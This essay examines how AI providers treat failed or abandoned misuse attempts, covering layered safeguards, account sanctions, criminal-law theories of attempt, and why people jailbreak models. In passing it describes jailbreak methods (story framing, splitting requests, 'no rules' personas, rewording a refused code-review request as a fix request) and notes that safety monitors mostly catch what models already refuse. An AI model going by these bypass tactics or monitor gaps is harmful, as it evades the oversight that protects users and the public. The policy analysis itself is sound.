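# How AI providers should treat attempted misuse that fails or is abandoned

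## What failed and abandoned misuse looks like, and what a provider can do about it

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model and offers it to users. Providers forbid some uses of their models, such as building weapons or planning violence, but some users ask for help with those things anyway. Attempted misuse is any effort to get a model to help with something harmful or forbidden, whether or not it works, and often it does not. A failed attempt yields no useful help, because the model refuses, a filter blocks it, or the user or the model isn't capable enough. An abandoned attempt is one the user gives up before getting what they wanted.

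When attempted misuse fails or is abandoned, nobody has come to harm through the model, but the provider has learned something about the user. It can ignore this, record it, warn the user, close the account or go to the police. The choice is hard because such attempts come from both dangerous and harmless people, and their transcripts can look much alike.

### How a request meets the safeguards

Providers combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers both model training and tools that providers add to the finished product, such as detectors for harmful outputs.

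Providers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, using ratings of its answers by people or other AI models. A trained model's refusal is an answer it generates, not the action of a separate system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, meant to exploit this weakness and make a model do what its safeguards forbid, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

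Providers therefore use classifiers, separate programs that score the user's prompt, the model's answer or both for signs of harm. According to the Gemini paper, classifiers are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones available. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has similar safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its list: safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

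Running a powerful classifier on every message takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers avoided this. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more powerful ones, which assess each answer in the context of the whole conversation. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. That rate is low, but a service with ten million exchanges a day would still block 5,000 of them, including some harmless ones wrongly treated as misuse.

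Human review comes last. When an automated system finds something suspicious, it can flag the conversation or the account as possible misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then assess the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for closer investigation. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". It is less clear how many flags a person sees. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), dated a week later, states only that the team "may review" flagged content.

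Failed attempts probably make up a large share of what providers' monitors flag. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026) reports its main finding in its title. If providers' own monitors behave the same way, most flags involve people who got nothing, while successful misuse tends to go undetected. A policy on failed attempts would then apply to most flags.

### Four ways a request can end

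A harmful request can succeed, meet a refusal, produce a useless answer, or simply stop because the user drops it.

Where a request was refused matters to anyone reading the log afterwards. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter called Jev, counts refusals at each stage separately. If a prompt scores above an upper threshold for harmfulness, Jev blocks it before it reaches the model. If the score falls in a middle range, the model answers and Jev then checks the answer. A request can therefore be blocked at the input, refused by the model, or blocked at the output. These may all look the same to the user, but a block at the output means the model had already written something the filter judged harmful. A jailbreak stopped there got past the model's training and was caught only by the last check, so it came closer to succeeding than a prompt that never reached the model.

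The same experiment shows why a provider should not read too much into a block. With input filtering on, Jev stopped 517 prompts from a collection of harmful requests, but also 24 from a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Even the label "refused" can be wrong. The researchers' keyword detector counted a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

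Useless answers are harder to spot than refusals, because the model appears to cooperate. The answer may be vague, wrong or missing the crucial step. In Perez and Sharma's main result, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system, and no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. Some attacks may still have drawn out answers to some of the questions, or less detailed answers. An attempt that got a less detailed answer failed only if the answer was of no use to the person who asked, and the provider usually has to guess whether it was.

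Abandonment, the last outcome, overlaps with the others. When a user meets a refusal and gives up, the attempt has both failed and been abandoned. Other users stop partway through a conversation while the model is still helping them. In both cases, the log shows only that the messages stopped. The user may have had second thoughts, switched to a competitor's model, or left to do something else.

### What a provider can do

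The possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, are these.

1. Nothing beyond the refusal. The user learns that the model will not help, and the matter ends there. In OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a block or a warning is the typical response.

2. A record. The provider keeps the conversation, or just the flag, and ties it to the account. This may change nothing for the user that day, but later steps depend on it. OpenAI weighs "past or repeat violations" when it chooses a penalty, and nobody can count repeats without keeping count.

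3. A warning. On OpenAI's help page about account restrictions, a warning tells the user that some activity may conflict with the rules; it does not by itself suspend anything. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company says that it warns users when it believes their prompts break its policy. For customers who connect their own software to the model, it ties warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account.

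4. A limit or a suspension. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive filters that the company may apply for a while to repeat violators, and lift after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI has chosen another method for violence. As Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company announced at the end of October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that several such endings may lead to a temporary pause of the account.

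5. A ban. This can reach further than one account. OpenAI may also close the same user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

6. Sharing with other companies. A person banned by one provider can sign up with the next, so companies have a reason to compare notes. In OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company lists two industry bodies among its partners, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition. The Tech Coalition runs Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules.

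7. A report to someone outside the industry. A referral is a report about a user that a provider makes to police on its own initiative. OpenAI makes one when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and by Constantin's account it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Child sexual abuse material follows a separate route: OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse.

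Warnings, limits, suspensions and bans are account sanctions, and providers can combine them with the other steps. The order is only rough. Sharing might mean passing on a name, which is serious for the person named, or the wording of a new jailbreak with no name attached. The second kind provides threat intelligence, which is knowledge of who is trying to misuse systems, how and for what. Providers use it to improve their defences.

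Responses also differ in whether the user finds out about them, which their severity doesn't show. Users notice a refusal or a ban, but they may never learn that the provider kept a record, shared a signal or made a referral, and they can hardly appeal a decision they don't know about.

### A completed breach and an unfinished harm

Trying to jailbreak a model is a violation in itself, even if the attempt fails and the misuse it was meant to enable never happens. In the same way, someone who climbs the fence of a closed factory to steal copper has trespassed, even if they find the doors locked and go home with nothing.

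The breach is of the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism, weapons development and real-money gambling. The rule predates that version, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not include it among the changes. Users who circumvent safeguards can lose access even if no harm follows.

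OpenAI seems to treat an attempted jailbreak as a breach of its rule against circumventing safeguards, even though a jailbreak that fails has, strictly speaking, circumvented nothing. The rule doesn't mention attempts, while elsewhere in the same policies OpenAI tells users not to attempt to extract the model's protected reasoning. But its help page lists "attempts to bypass safety filters" among the grounds for a warning, and its April statement on community safety says it may prohibit attempts to circumvent safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* leaves less room for argument because its examples of bypassing guardrails include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorisation, which a user has done as soon as they send the prompt.

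The same prompt is only a very early step toward harm. A person who asks how to make a poison and is refused still lacks the recipe and the ingredients, and may not have firmly decided to use them.

A user can break the rule against circumvention without putting anyone in danger, for example by tricking a model into telling filthy jokes. A message asking in plain words how to poison a spouse is more alarming, but the circumvention rule barely applies to it because the user tried no trick. The rules against violence fit better, though under those rules the attempt is unfinished. A provider that looks only at the breach never has to work out what the user wanted, which makes enforcement simple, but it then treats the user who wanted jokes the same as one who used the same trick to get help with a poisoning.

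Anthropic states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and it lets people in fields such as cybersecurity apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. Permission also matters for safety testing. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", while Anthropic invites people to find vulnerabilities in its models through private programmes and has an address where users can report jailbreaks.

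### Why compare this with criminal law, and where the comparison fails

Criminal courts have dealt for centuries with people who tried to do something terrible but failed or stopped. They have had to decide how much weight to give to intent, when preparation becomes an attempt, how to treat a plan that could never have worked, and whether a change of heart should count in someone's favour. AI providers face the same questions, mostly with much less experience. The legal concepts help because they separate factors that a single label such as "policy violation" combines.

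They only partly apply to providers, though. A court judges a past act to decide whether the person deserves punishment. A provider mainly wants to prevent harm and, unlike a court, can refuse to supply what the person needs. Refusing may prevent much of the harm before anyone considers a sanction. The remaining risk is that the user will try again or try elsewhere, and assessing it means predicting what the person will do more than judging what they did.

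A provider also has different evidence from a prosecutor. It has the user's exact words, which many prosecutors lack, but little else. It cannot search a garage or question a neighbour. OpenAI acknowledges that a user who poses a real danger may never mention an attack's target, means or timing in a chat.

A provider can act without proof or a hearing. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Anthropic may limit or end access if it only suspects a violation. Both companies offer appeals, but only after the sanction, and the company that wrote and applied the rule also hears the appeal. Losing a chatbot account is much less serious than losing one's liberty, so a lower standard of proof is easier to defend. That defence is weaker if the provider refers the user to the police, because a suspicion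 that was enough to close an account may then bring officers to the user's home.

### Five invented cases

The following cases are invented, and most include facts that a provider would often lack. For example, a provider can't prove from a chat log that the user is a novelist.

- Case A: A hobbyist tries a known jailbreak for fun. The model refuses, and the hobbyist leaves.

- Case B: A novelist asks for a realistic poisoning. The model refuses, and the novelist rewords the request twice.

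- Case C: An account sends 300 reworded requests for help with a nerve agent. The model refuses every one. Who is behind the account, and why they are asking, is unknown.

- Case D: A user describes attacking a school and gives its name. The model refuses. An hour later the user writes that they did not mean it.

- Case E: A security researcher probes a model's safeguards without the provider's permission, in order to publish a flaw.

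## Does failure make an attempt less serious?

In Cases A to D the model refused and the users got nothing. With a slightly weaker safeguard, some of them might have got what they wanted by typing the same words. It isn't obvious that the refusal should count in their favour, since it was the provider's doing.

Criminal courts usually punish failed attempts less severely than successful ones. The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), found this hard to justify. He imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice. Dee hits and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and serves a short sentence for attempted murder, even though neither chose whether his bullet would hit.

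### The argument for equal treatment

The argument for treating Dee and Dum alike has three premises.

1. People are answerable only for what they control.
2. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, which nobody controls.
3. The response to a person should depend on how much that person is to blame.

If all three hold, success should make no difference to the response. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff sets out the argument at length in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) before rejecting its conclusion. In his version, Pat and Jill each fire at someone they mean to kill. Jill kills her victim, but Pat misses because hers happens to move. Pat did everything she could to kill her victim, so she can hardly take credit for the miss.

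Others accept the conclusion. *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, a chapter of Alexander, Ferzan and Morse's book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), argues that the harm a person causes does not change what they deserve. Walen's critical reply, *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* (2010), quotes the book's slogan: "Choice is a desert basis. Causation is not." On this view, blame depends on the risks people knowingly took and their reasons for taking them, because people choose which risks to take but not how those risks turn out.

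### Do people answer only for what they control?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the Control Principle, which holds that people should be morally judged only for what they control. This principle explains why we stop blaming a woman who stepped on our toes once we learn that somebody pushed her. But we blame murderers more than people who tried to murder and failed, even when only luck separates them. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we judge people partly for things they did not control.

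Thomas Nagel argued that the principle, applied consistently, leaves hardly anything to judge. Luck affects not only results but also the situations people face. Some Germans who collaborated with the Nazis might have led decent lives if their employers had sent them to Argentina in 1929. Luck also shapes people's temperament and the earlier causes of everything they do. Once we subtract all of it, Nagel wrote, the area of genuine agency shrinks "to an extensionless point". The premise then excuses both Dum and Dee instead of making them equally blameworthy, because neither chose whatever made him a man who shoots at his enemies. Someone who wants to discount luck in results but not the other kinds needs a reason for stopping there, and a good one is hard to find.

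Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, and may want to make amends. What we cause seems to matter morally, whether or not we controlled it. Defenders of the Control Principle can accept that the driver has this feeling but deny that it reflects blameworthiness. Michael Zimmerman, for instance, separates how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. A successful killer is responsible for a death, unlike someone who tries to kill and fails, but the two may be equally blameworthy.

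Duff bases his own objection on relief. Suppose I shoot my enemy, feel horror at what I have done, and then find that he has only fainted. I am relieved for his sake, but also for mine, because I have not become a murderer. Duff thinks the law should express this difference. A conviction for attempted murder conveys that the person wrongfully tried to kill and, thank God, failed. He developed the view in his later book *Criminal Attempts* (1996). The review *Analyzing Criminal Attempts* (1998) quotes his claim that success and failure are "intrinsic to the actions as we understand them".

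Richard Lippke, in *Harm Matters* (2017), also defends lighter punishment for failure but doubts that such feelings can support it, since they may be irrational. Experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lend his doubt some support. When Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed people two scenarios that differed only in outcome, most judged the agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more if the outcome was bad, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. The studies concerned carelessness rather than deliberate wrongdoing, but a provider's reviewer also sees one conversation at a time and may infer a worse motive because the model happened to answer.

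There is less reason for the relief Duff describes when the attempt was a request to a chatbot. A user who failed to get a recipe for poison has only avoided having the recipe, and would still have had to use it to become a poisoner.

### How much of success is luck?

Success also depends on effort and skill, so it may be evidence about the person. Lewis considers this as a reason for punishing success more. Wholehearted attempts involve more planning and persistence than half-hearted ones, are more dangerous, and succeed more often. He agrees that courts should punish wholehearted attempts more severely, but thinks it unjust to judge wholeheartedness by success, because determined people often fail and half-hearted ones sometimes succeed. Similarly, we wouldn't give older criminals longer sentences because of their age, even if they turned out to be more wholehearted on average.

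Success is an even worse measure of determination for a provider. A user whose first prompt gets an answer doesn't need to persist, while the account in Case C sent 300 reworded requests and got nothing. The provider can see the effort directly in the log instead of inferring it from the result.

Duff limits the comparison to attempts in which the person has done everything they set out to do and only outside events prevent success. A refused request fits this description only as a breach of the provider's rules, because once the user has sent the prompt, the outcome depends on the model. The argument from luck therefore gives a provider reason to treat refused and successful jailbreakers alike as rule-breakers, but it doesn't put either on a par with someone who has put poison in a cup.

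Alexander and Ferzan go further. According to Walen, they think a person becomes culpable only on unleashing a risk that they can no longer control. The contents list of their later book, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, includes the heading "Acts Preparatory to Unleashing Risks Are Not Culpable". Walen finds this view deeply mistaken. Under it, a gunman who chases a man through a crowd and never gets a clear shot would be guilty only of causing fear, like a practical joker with a toy gun.

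A user who obtains instructions for a nerve agent has not yet imposed a risk on anyone and could still throw the instructions away. Oddly, then, the theory that gives no credit for failure also clears most of the people an AI provider catches, including those who got an answer. Walen's gunman seems to me a fair objection to the theory.

### Should the response follow blame?

Lippke rejects the third premise. He thinks that harm mostly determines the sentence, while blame only adjusts it. In his view, the state punishes offenders by inflicting a loss proportionate to the one they inflicted. Someone whose attempt failed has inflicted no such loss, so the state's reasons for punishing them are mainly to deter people or to keep dangerous people away from the public.

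Walen also makes a practical argument for punishing most severely where harm results. Everyone takes some culpable risks, and policing them all would require unbearable intrusion. A provider is in nearly the opposite position, because it can see refused prompts in its logs but not the harm that misuse causes. If it waited for harm before acting, it would mostly have to rely on news reports. Walen's worry about intrusion still applies, though, because the provider can detect failed attempts only by monitoring everyone's conversations.

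Gideon Yaffe's *Criminal Attempts* (2014), an article that restates and revises the theory of his book *Attempts* (2010), explains why failure can matter without excusing the attempt. In his example, a father tells his daughter that she will lose her ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. He catches her charging toward it, and she protests that he never told her not to try. She still deserves to lose the ice cream. Under what Yaffe calls the Transfer Principle, a legitimate ban on doing something also bans trying to do it. By that reasoning, OpenAI's rule against circumventing safeguards also covers failed jailbreaks.

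The principle also implies that providers should never punish a failed attempt more severely than they would have if it had succeeded. Every reason for punishing an attempt is also a reason for punishing the completed act, and completion may add further reasons.

### Lewis's penal lottery

Lewis found none of the usual defences of leniency convincing, so he constructed a new one. It begins with an imaginary punishment in which everyone who tries to kill someone must draw a straw, whether or not the victim dies, and whoever draws a short one is put to death. The odds match the danger that the person created, so someone who exposed a victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones.

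Lewis then alters the lottery step by step, and claims that no step makes it less just. First, an official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret. Next, the official announces the result at once. Winners then get a short prison term, so that people still take the trial seriously. The official then replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. In the last version, the original crime serves as its own re-enactment. The criminal dies if the victim died, and serves the short term if the victim lived.

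Courts already use this last version. Dee and Dum receive the same sentence, a place in the lottery, and Dee loses. Treating Dum leniently then doesn't mean he is less guilty, and the practice is as fair as a lottery would be. Lewis suspected that this isn't fair enough, but wrote, "I don't understand why not."

A provider that closed accounts only when a jailbreak worked would be running a similar lottery, since a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. This lottery would be harder to defend than Lewis's, in which criminals know the stakes and each faces the same risk he imposed on his victim. A user's odds depend largely on how well the provider built its filter, which the user usually cannot know.

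### How the law grades attempts

Two traditions in criminal law correspond to the two sides of this dispute. Subjectivists judge an attempt by what the person meant to do, while objectivists judge it by the harm or danger it caused. Yaffe points out that subjectivists must show that they aren't punishing mere thoughts, and objectivists must find something wrong in conduct that hurt nobody, such as the risk it created or how near it came to harm.

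The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states follow in part, gives strong weight to a person's purpose. According to a treatise section titled *Model Penal Code*, the Code's approach to attempts targets people who have "manifested a propensity to engage in dangerous criminal activity". Section 5.05(1) therefore gives an attempt the same grade as the crime attempted, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony, the most serious kind, is a second-degree felony.

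States have adapted the idea in different ways. Section 905 of the Pennsylvania Statutes (2026) gives an attempt the same grade as the completed crime, but lets a court dismiss a case if the conduct was so unlikely to lead to a crime that neither the conduct nor the person presents a public danger. The official commentary to the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) justifies equal grades on the ground that the sentence should reflect the defendant's need for correction, which depends on their disposition and generally not on the result. Murder, which then carried a special sentence, was an exception.

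New York gives more weight to completion, and for most felonies puts the attempt in a lower class than the completed crime. But the New York Penal Law's *Attempt to Commit a Crime; Punishment* (2020) keeps attempts at some crimes with severe potential harm in the top class, including first-degree murder and the most serious offences of possessing or using chemical or biological weapons.

Even when the law grades an attempt as equal to the completed crime, judges may not sentence it equally. Duff notes that English courts may in principle punish most attempts as severely as the completed crime, but typically don't. One judge told a man who had thrown corrosive fluid at a girl and missed that he deserved no credit for her escape, but still cut his sentence substantially because she had escaped.

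### Deterrence and the cost of failing

Deterrence alone is a reason to penalize failed attempts, even though they bring the person nothing. In *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990), the economist Steven Shavell shows that punishing failed attempts raises the chance that a person who makes an attempt will be sanctioned. People weigh what they stand to gain against the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so raising that chance strengthens deterrence.

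A higher penalty for completed harm could have the same effect, but penalties have limits. In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985), Shavell notes that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything the person owns.

Let *c* be the chance that a court catches and punishes the person, *q* the chance that the attempt causes harm, *H* the sanction for harm and *F* the sanction for failure. Then

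expected sanction = *c* × [*q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *F*].

Suppose an attempt is worth 20 to the person making it, in the same units as the sanctions. It has a 25% chance of causing harm, half of all offenders are caught, and the highest possible sanction is 100. If the court punishes only harm, the expected sanction is at most 0.5 × 0.25 × 100, or 12.5, so the person goes ahead. Deterring them would require a sanction above 160, which the court cannot impose. If the court also imposes 40 for a failed attempt, the expected sanction rises to 27.5 and the person is deterred.

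Shavell argues that a court that knows all about an act can set the same sanction for an attempt as for the harm it might have caused, but that a court with less information should find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. For AI providers, the stage at which their safeguards stopped a request is some evidence of that likelihood.

A heavy penalty for failure gives people who have started a crime less reason to stop. Yaffe cites economists on the need for such an incentive, among them Omri Ben-Shahar, co-author with Alon Harel of *Economics of the Law of Criminal Attempts* (1996). In the example, someone who has missed once and expects to be caught risks a further penalty of 60 by shooting again. If the penalty for failure were already 100, a second shot would add nothing to it. Yaffe observes that a lighter penalty for failure provides the incentive without a special defence for those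 who stop. Lewis would provide it by punishing two attempts more than one, whatever their results.

The same problem arises with account bans. If a provider bans users for a single refused jailbreak, but the ban takes an hour to arrive, a user has nothing to lose by trying fifty more times in that hour. A warning after the first attempt gives the user a reason to stop, because they can still keep the account.

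Shavell's model suits providers in one way, because their heaviest sanction is mild. Suppose a ban is a loss of 10 units to a user, a jailbreak works 5% of the time, and monitors catch 20% of successes and 80% of failures. Banning users only for successes gives an expected sanction of 0.1 units per attempt. Banning them for failures as well adds 7.6, so almost all the deterrence comes from acting on failures.

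But the threat of a ban works best on the least dangerous people. A hobbyist for whom a jailbreak is worth 2 will give it up, while someone who badly wants a nerve agent won't care about losing 10, and may have a second account. The calculation also leaves out the harm to innocent users whom the monitors flag by mistake, and assumes that people know about the ban beforehand.

### What a provider would be asking

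A provider that wants to treat users as they deserve has to judge what they were trying to do and how hard they tried. Failure hardly affects that judgment, which is also the one a company is least able to make.

Future danger is a different question, which depends on what the person is likely to do next and what means they now have to do it. Prevention alone can justify action after a failed attempt. The treatise's section on *Punishing Attempts* notes that an offender is likely to remain a threat whether or not she succeeded. The user in Case C may try again tomorrow with a better jailbreak, and the provider doesn't need to show that the user deserves a penalty to justify closing or restricting the account.

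The aim of prevention can also justify doing nothing. If the hobbyist in Case A wanted only to see whether a trick worked, and has left, a sanction prevents no harm and may drive away a harmless customer. A provider focused on prevention can ignore a deliberate breach without difficulty, though a court focused on deserved punishment would find that awkward. Even criminal law allows this to some extent, as Pennsylvania's power of dismissal shows. The treatise also mentions that attempt laws let the police step in before a crime is complete. A provider can step in early by refusing the request, without imposing any sanction.

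To deter misuse, a penalty must change the behaviour of this user or other people. A secret record deters nobody, though it may be useful for other purposes.

Learning from an attempt requires the least judgement of the person who made it. The provider can often use what the attempt reveals about methods and weak points without knowing who sent the prompt. It may learn as much from a researcher's failed probe in Case E as from a criminal's. It usually learns more from successful attempts, since they expose an actual weakness, but 300 failures show which wordings people are trying and where the next weakness might appear.

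### The same prompt and a weaker safeguard

Suppose two users with the same purpose send identically worded requests for help with a nerve agent to two different companies' models. One model refuses, while the other has a weaker filter and gives a useful answer.

The two users seem to deserve equal blame, but that depends on what they knew. Lewis distinguishes the objective chance of harm from the chance as the offender saw it. If neither user knew which filter was weaker, both saw the same chance of harm, although one request was far more likely to work. If the second user chose their model because its filter was weak, the success came from planning as well as luck.

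The danger differs between the two cases. The second user has the answer and will keep it even if the provider closes the account, so that provider may have to consider warning someone outside the company. The first provider can begin by making sure that its refusals hold. A refusal delays the user without making them any less dangerous, since they might still go to the second company.

In practice, if monitors mostly flag what models already refuse, a user who was refused may lose their account while one who got the answer keeps theirs. This is the reverse of what Yaffe's ceiling requires, though it could happen without anyone at either company intending it. A provider could partly correct for it by treating a serious refused request as a lead and searching its logs for similar requests that its model answered.

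## What the user was trying to do: intent, fiction, curiosity and research

A chat log shows what a user typed, but seldom why. A poisoner, a novelist and someone who has just watched a crime series can all ask the same question about arsenic, and a model may refuse all three. Courts are familiar with this problem from attempted crimes. A failed attempt may leave no body and no missing money, so the person's intent can be all that makes the act a crime.

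### What counts as intent

The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four guilty states of mind. A person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't.

Suppose five people ask a model how to make a poisonous gas.

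- Rosa wants to kill her neighbour.
- Tom wants to kill the rats in a cellar, and is practically certain that the gas will also kill the man who sleeps there.
- Maya wants to fumigate her flat. She knows the gas could seep through the wall and kill someone, and decides to chance it.
- Pavel has the same plan as Maya, but the people next door never cross his mind.
- Nora has been reading about the First World War.

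Their messages could be identical. If everyone but Nora went on to release the gas and nobody died, most American states could convict only Rosa and Tom of attempted murder. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission found in its *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) that most states seem to accept either purpose or something close to knowledge for an attempt, though a few require purpose. Nora's idle interest isn't a guilty state of mind.

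A purpose can also be conditional. Rosa might plan to use the gas only if her neighbour complains again, but under the Model Penal Code she would still have the purpose of killing him. A user who wants a weapon "just in case" is therefore closer to Rosa than to Nora.

### Why an attempt takes more intent than the finished crime

The treatise section *§ 27.05 Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts* gives the example of a woman who blindfolds herself and fires a pistol into a room she knows is occupied. If someone dies, she may be guilty of murder, because she recklessly disregarded human life. If she hits nobody, almost no American court would convict her of attempted murder, since she wasn't trying to kill anyone. Critics find it illogical that prosecutors have to prove more about her state of mind when nobody dies.

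Defenders of the rule argue that someone who meant to kill and missed still has an "unspent intent" and may try again. A driver who speeds to catch a flight and luckily hits nobody has no such intent.

Courts also worry that a recklessness standard would allow too many charges. The D.C. commission notes that if recklessness were enough, prosecutors could charge a speeding driver with a separate attempted homicide for every pedestrian the car passed. Colorado recognises attempted reckless manslaughter, and is probably alone in this, according to H2O's *Note on Mens Rea for Attempt*, part of an online casebook. Even there, the state supreme court threw out a charge that a drunk driver had recklessly attempted to kill everyone nearby. Reckless people can still be punished without an attempt charge, since twenty-four states have a general offence of reckless endangerment, typically a misdemeanour.

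Both reasons apply to AI providers. Many people ask dangerous questions carelessly, and a provider that counted carelessness as attempted harm would have to treat Maya like Rosa. It could instead copy the states and write a separate rule with a milder response for careless requests. Unspent intent also explains why purpose matters to a provider that cares only about prevention, because Rosa will probably look for another source after a refusal, while Nora may forget that she asked.

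### Bypassing a safeguard and using the answer

According to the treatise, to attempt a crime, a person must intend the act itself and do it in order to commit the crime. A hunter who fires in the woods and wounds a stranger intended to pull the trigger, but she is guilty of attempted murder only if she meant to kill him.

A jailbreak prompt is excellent evidence that the user wanted to get past a safeguard, since nobody accidentally writes three paragraphs telling a model that it is a character with no rules. It is much weaker evidence of what the user would have done with the answer. People who argue that a user "tried to bypass a safeguard, so meant harm" treat proof of the first intent as proof of the second.

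Disguising a request is some evidence of harmful intent. People with an ordinary reason for asking can usually ask directly, and a disguise suggests the user knew the plain request would break the rules. But someone can know that and not want to hurt anybody. Filters also block harmless requests, which gives innocent users a reason to disguise theirs.

A dispute of this kind took two of the most capable models offline in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, disabled the models for every customer. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris, who had seen the government's report on the jailbreak. Researchers had given Fable 5 code with known or planted security flaws and asked it to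 "review the code for security issues". It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did, and after some manual work they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris said this was not a bypass, because people who defend software do the same thing every day.

In a log, that session would look like a successful jailbreak, with a refusal followed by a reworded request that worked. Officials may have had some reason to worry about the output, since a script that tests a repair might help someone attack the unrepaired version. But that concern would apply whatever the researchers intended.

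Assuming the worst about users makes sense when testing models. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime for *LJ-Bench*, which tests whether models will answer them. They assume that anyone asking intends actual harm, while acknowledging that people also ask such questions for academic, legal or educational reasons. The users in a test are imaginary, so a wrong guess about them hurts nobody. A provider that made the same assumption about its customers would end up banning people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as criminal lawyers.

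### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about why they jailbreak language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They began with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also asked people to demonstrate an attack on screen, then sorted what they heard into categories, without a hypothesis to test.

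More than half of the participants attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were curious about what the models could do, and one described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error for an hour or two. Many also worried about the technology and wanted to show how easily its safeguards broke. Others did it for a living, hoped to be hired to do it, or enjoyed the attention online.

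Some participants made a game of getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, suggest some crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Players pick targets like methamphetamine because the model is supposed to refuse them, and a more shocking answer is a more impressive win. A serious subject is therefore weaker evidence of intent than it seems. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, contestants nearly always had to make the model output "I have been PWNED", a sentence with no practical use.

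Persistence is also ambiguous. Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Effort shows how much someone wants to get past the safeguard, but people can work as hard to solve a puzzle as to plan a murder. This makes the 300 reworded requests in Case C weaker evidence of harmful intent, although few people would keep asking about a nerve agent for that long just for fun.

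A provider can't use the study to estimate what share of jailbreak attempts are harmless. The participants described their own motives, and the researchers accept that participants were unlikely to admit to a crime. The researchers also recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which someone seeking a weapon has good reason not to do, and they included the absence of malice in their definition of the activity. Models could also do far less in early 2023, so criminals had less to gain from them. To estimate the share, a provider would need a random sample of its own flagged accounts and some way of finding out what those users wanted.

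The hobbyist in Case A is much like these participants: he clearly intended to bypass the safeguard but not to use the answer. By the standards of criminal law, he attempted nothing beyond breaking the provider's rules. The provider doesn't know that he is a hobbyist, but it can look for signs. Someone testing the safeguard may paste in a jailbreak copied from the internet, switch between unrelated forbidden topics and leave once one of them gets an answer. Someone who plans to use the answer is more likely to stay on one subject and ask about quantities, materials and next steps. These signs are plausible guesses, and a provider should not ban or clear anyone because of just one.

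### When talk of a crime is fantasy

In 2012 the wife of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, found online chats in which he discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including her. Federal prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to kidnap. They had to prove that Valle had agreed to a kidnapping, that he intended it to happen, and that he or a co-conspirator had done something to further it (Ek 2015, *Conspiracy and the Fantasy Defense*).

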